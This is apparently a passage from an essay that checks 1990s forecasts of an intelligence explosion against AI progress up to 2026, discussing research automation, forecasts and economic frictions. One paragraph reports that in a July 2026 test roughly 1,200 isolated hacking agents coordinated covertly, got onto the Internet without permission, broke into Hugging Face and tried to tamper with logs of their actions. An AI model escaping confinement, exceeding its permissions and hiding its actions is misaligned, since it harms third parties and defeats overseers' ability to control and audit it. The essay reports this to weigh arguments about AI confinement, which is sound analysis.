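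More might have replied that a million researchers with the same chips and the same ideas could still be stuck. Chan and colleagues take that problem seriously, and conclude only that there is a path to an intelligence explosion consistent with the evidence. They agree that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold. They think newer systems are probably approaching it, and that by mid-2028, on some extrapolations, AI could automate research projects that take months.

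Forecasters disagree about how likely this is. In August 2025, METR published a study in which experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He and the METR forecasters could both be right, because he was predicting a capability and they were predicting its effect on progress. Clark and Pachocki also work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, which gives them knowledge that outsiders lack and perhaps a reason to expect success.

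### The claims of the 1990s

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the first date. By September 2026, machines had beaten people at some research tasks, but they still needed supervision and failed at other work that experts could do. With 2030 still more than three years away, the rest of his forecast could prove right or wrong. His record was still better than that of Good, whose dates had all passed without the machine he expected.

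Vinge's idea that improving people would be the easier route has held up less well. The systems closest to superhuman research ability are computer programs, and Chan and colleagues mention brain-computer interfaces only in a speculative note about what AI might help to develop. Vinge had a point in a looser sense, since people working with AI assistants did most AI research in 2026, and he had counted a person with a good workstation as an early case of intelligence amplification.

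AI systems have so far improved through many versions, from tasks that take a person seconds in 2023 to tasks that take hours or days in 2026, while their makers measured the change. This contradicts the surprise awakening that Vinge thought possible, in which the decisive machine appears when researchers adjust a few parameters in a model that has never done anything before. Christiano's expectation that slightly worse versions would come first fits the record much better. Later steps may still be abrupt, and the record doesn't bear on whether any machine is "awake" in the sense of being conscious.

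The machines' behaviour did surprise people. In July 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the Internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This supports Vinge's doubts about physical confinement, especially since the agents were not superhuman. But they got out by exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, whereas Vinge had imagined a machine escaping by giving its keepers helpful advice.

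Yudkowsky also expected a small seed AI to start far below human ability and improve itself to that level. Large companies have instead approached human ability with enormous amounts of computing power and thousands of staff. He was right that software could improve faster than hardware, and the models of 2025 and 2026 depend on that difference.

Nobody has tested whether a jump could happen within hours, because no system has yet taken over the whole of AI research. The published models give the idea little support. Chan and colleagues' calculation takes more than a year to reach a tenfold speed-up, and Davidson and Houlden thought that even ten years of progress in one year was unlikely. The models fit the upper end of Yudkowsky's range of one hour to one year much better than the lower end. A jump within hours would need an AI that could improve itself greatly without a new training run,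 a large experiment or more chips. That may be possible, but the evidence for it is no better than it was in 1998.

The frictions More described fit the record well. He had pointed out that businesses took decades to gain much from computers, and something similar seems to be happening with AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Benford had warned about angry neighbours, and local opposition did stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These frictions slow down the systems of 2026, but More and Benford were predicting what would slow down a superintelligence. Vinge's reply, that superhuman minds would soon build their own infrastructure, remains untested.

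Hanson was right that improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite evidence from computer chips, farming and drug development that a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers. Even at an r of 1.9, each doubling of software needs 44 per cent more work than the last. But rising difficulty prevents a runaway only if it rises at least as fast as the machines' ability to do the work. The central estimates of r suggest that it rises more slowly, though two of the three intervals include values at which Hanson would be right. All three estimates come from research that people did while their supply of chips was growing.
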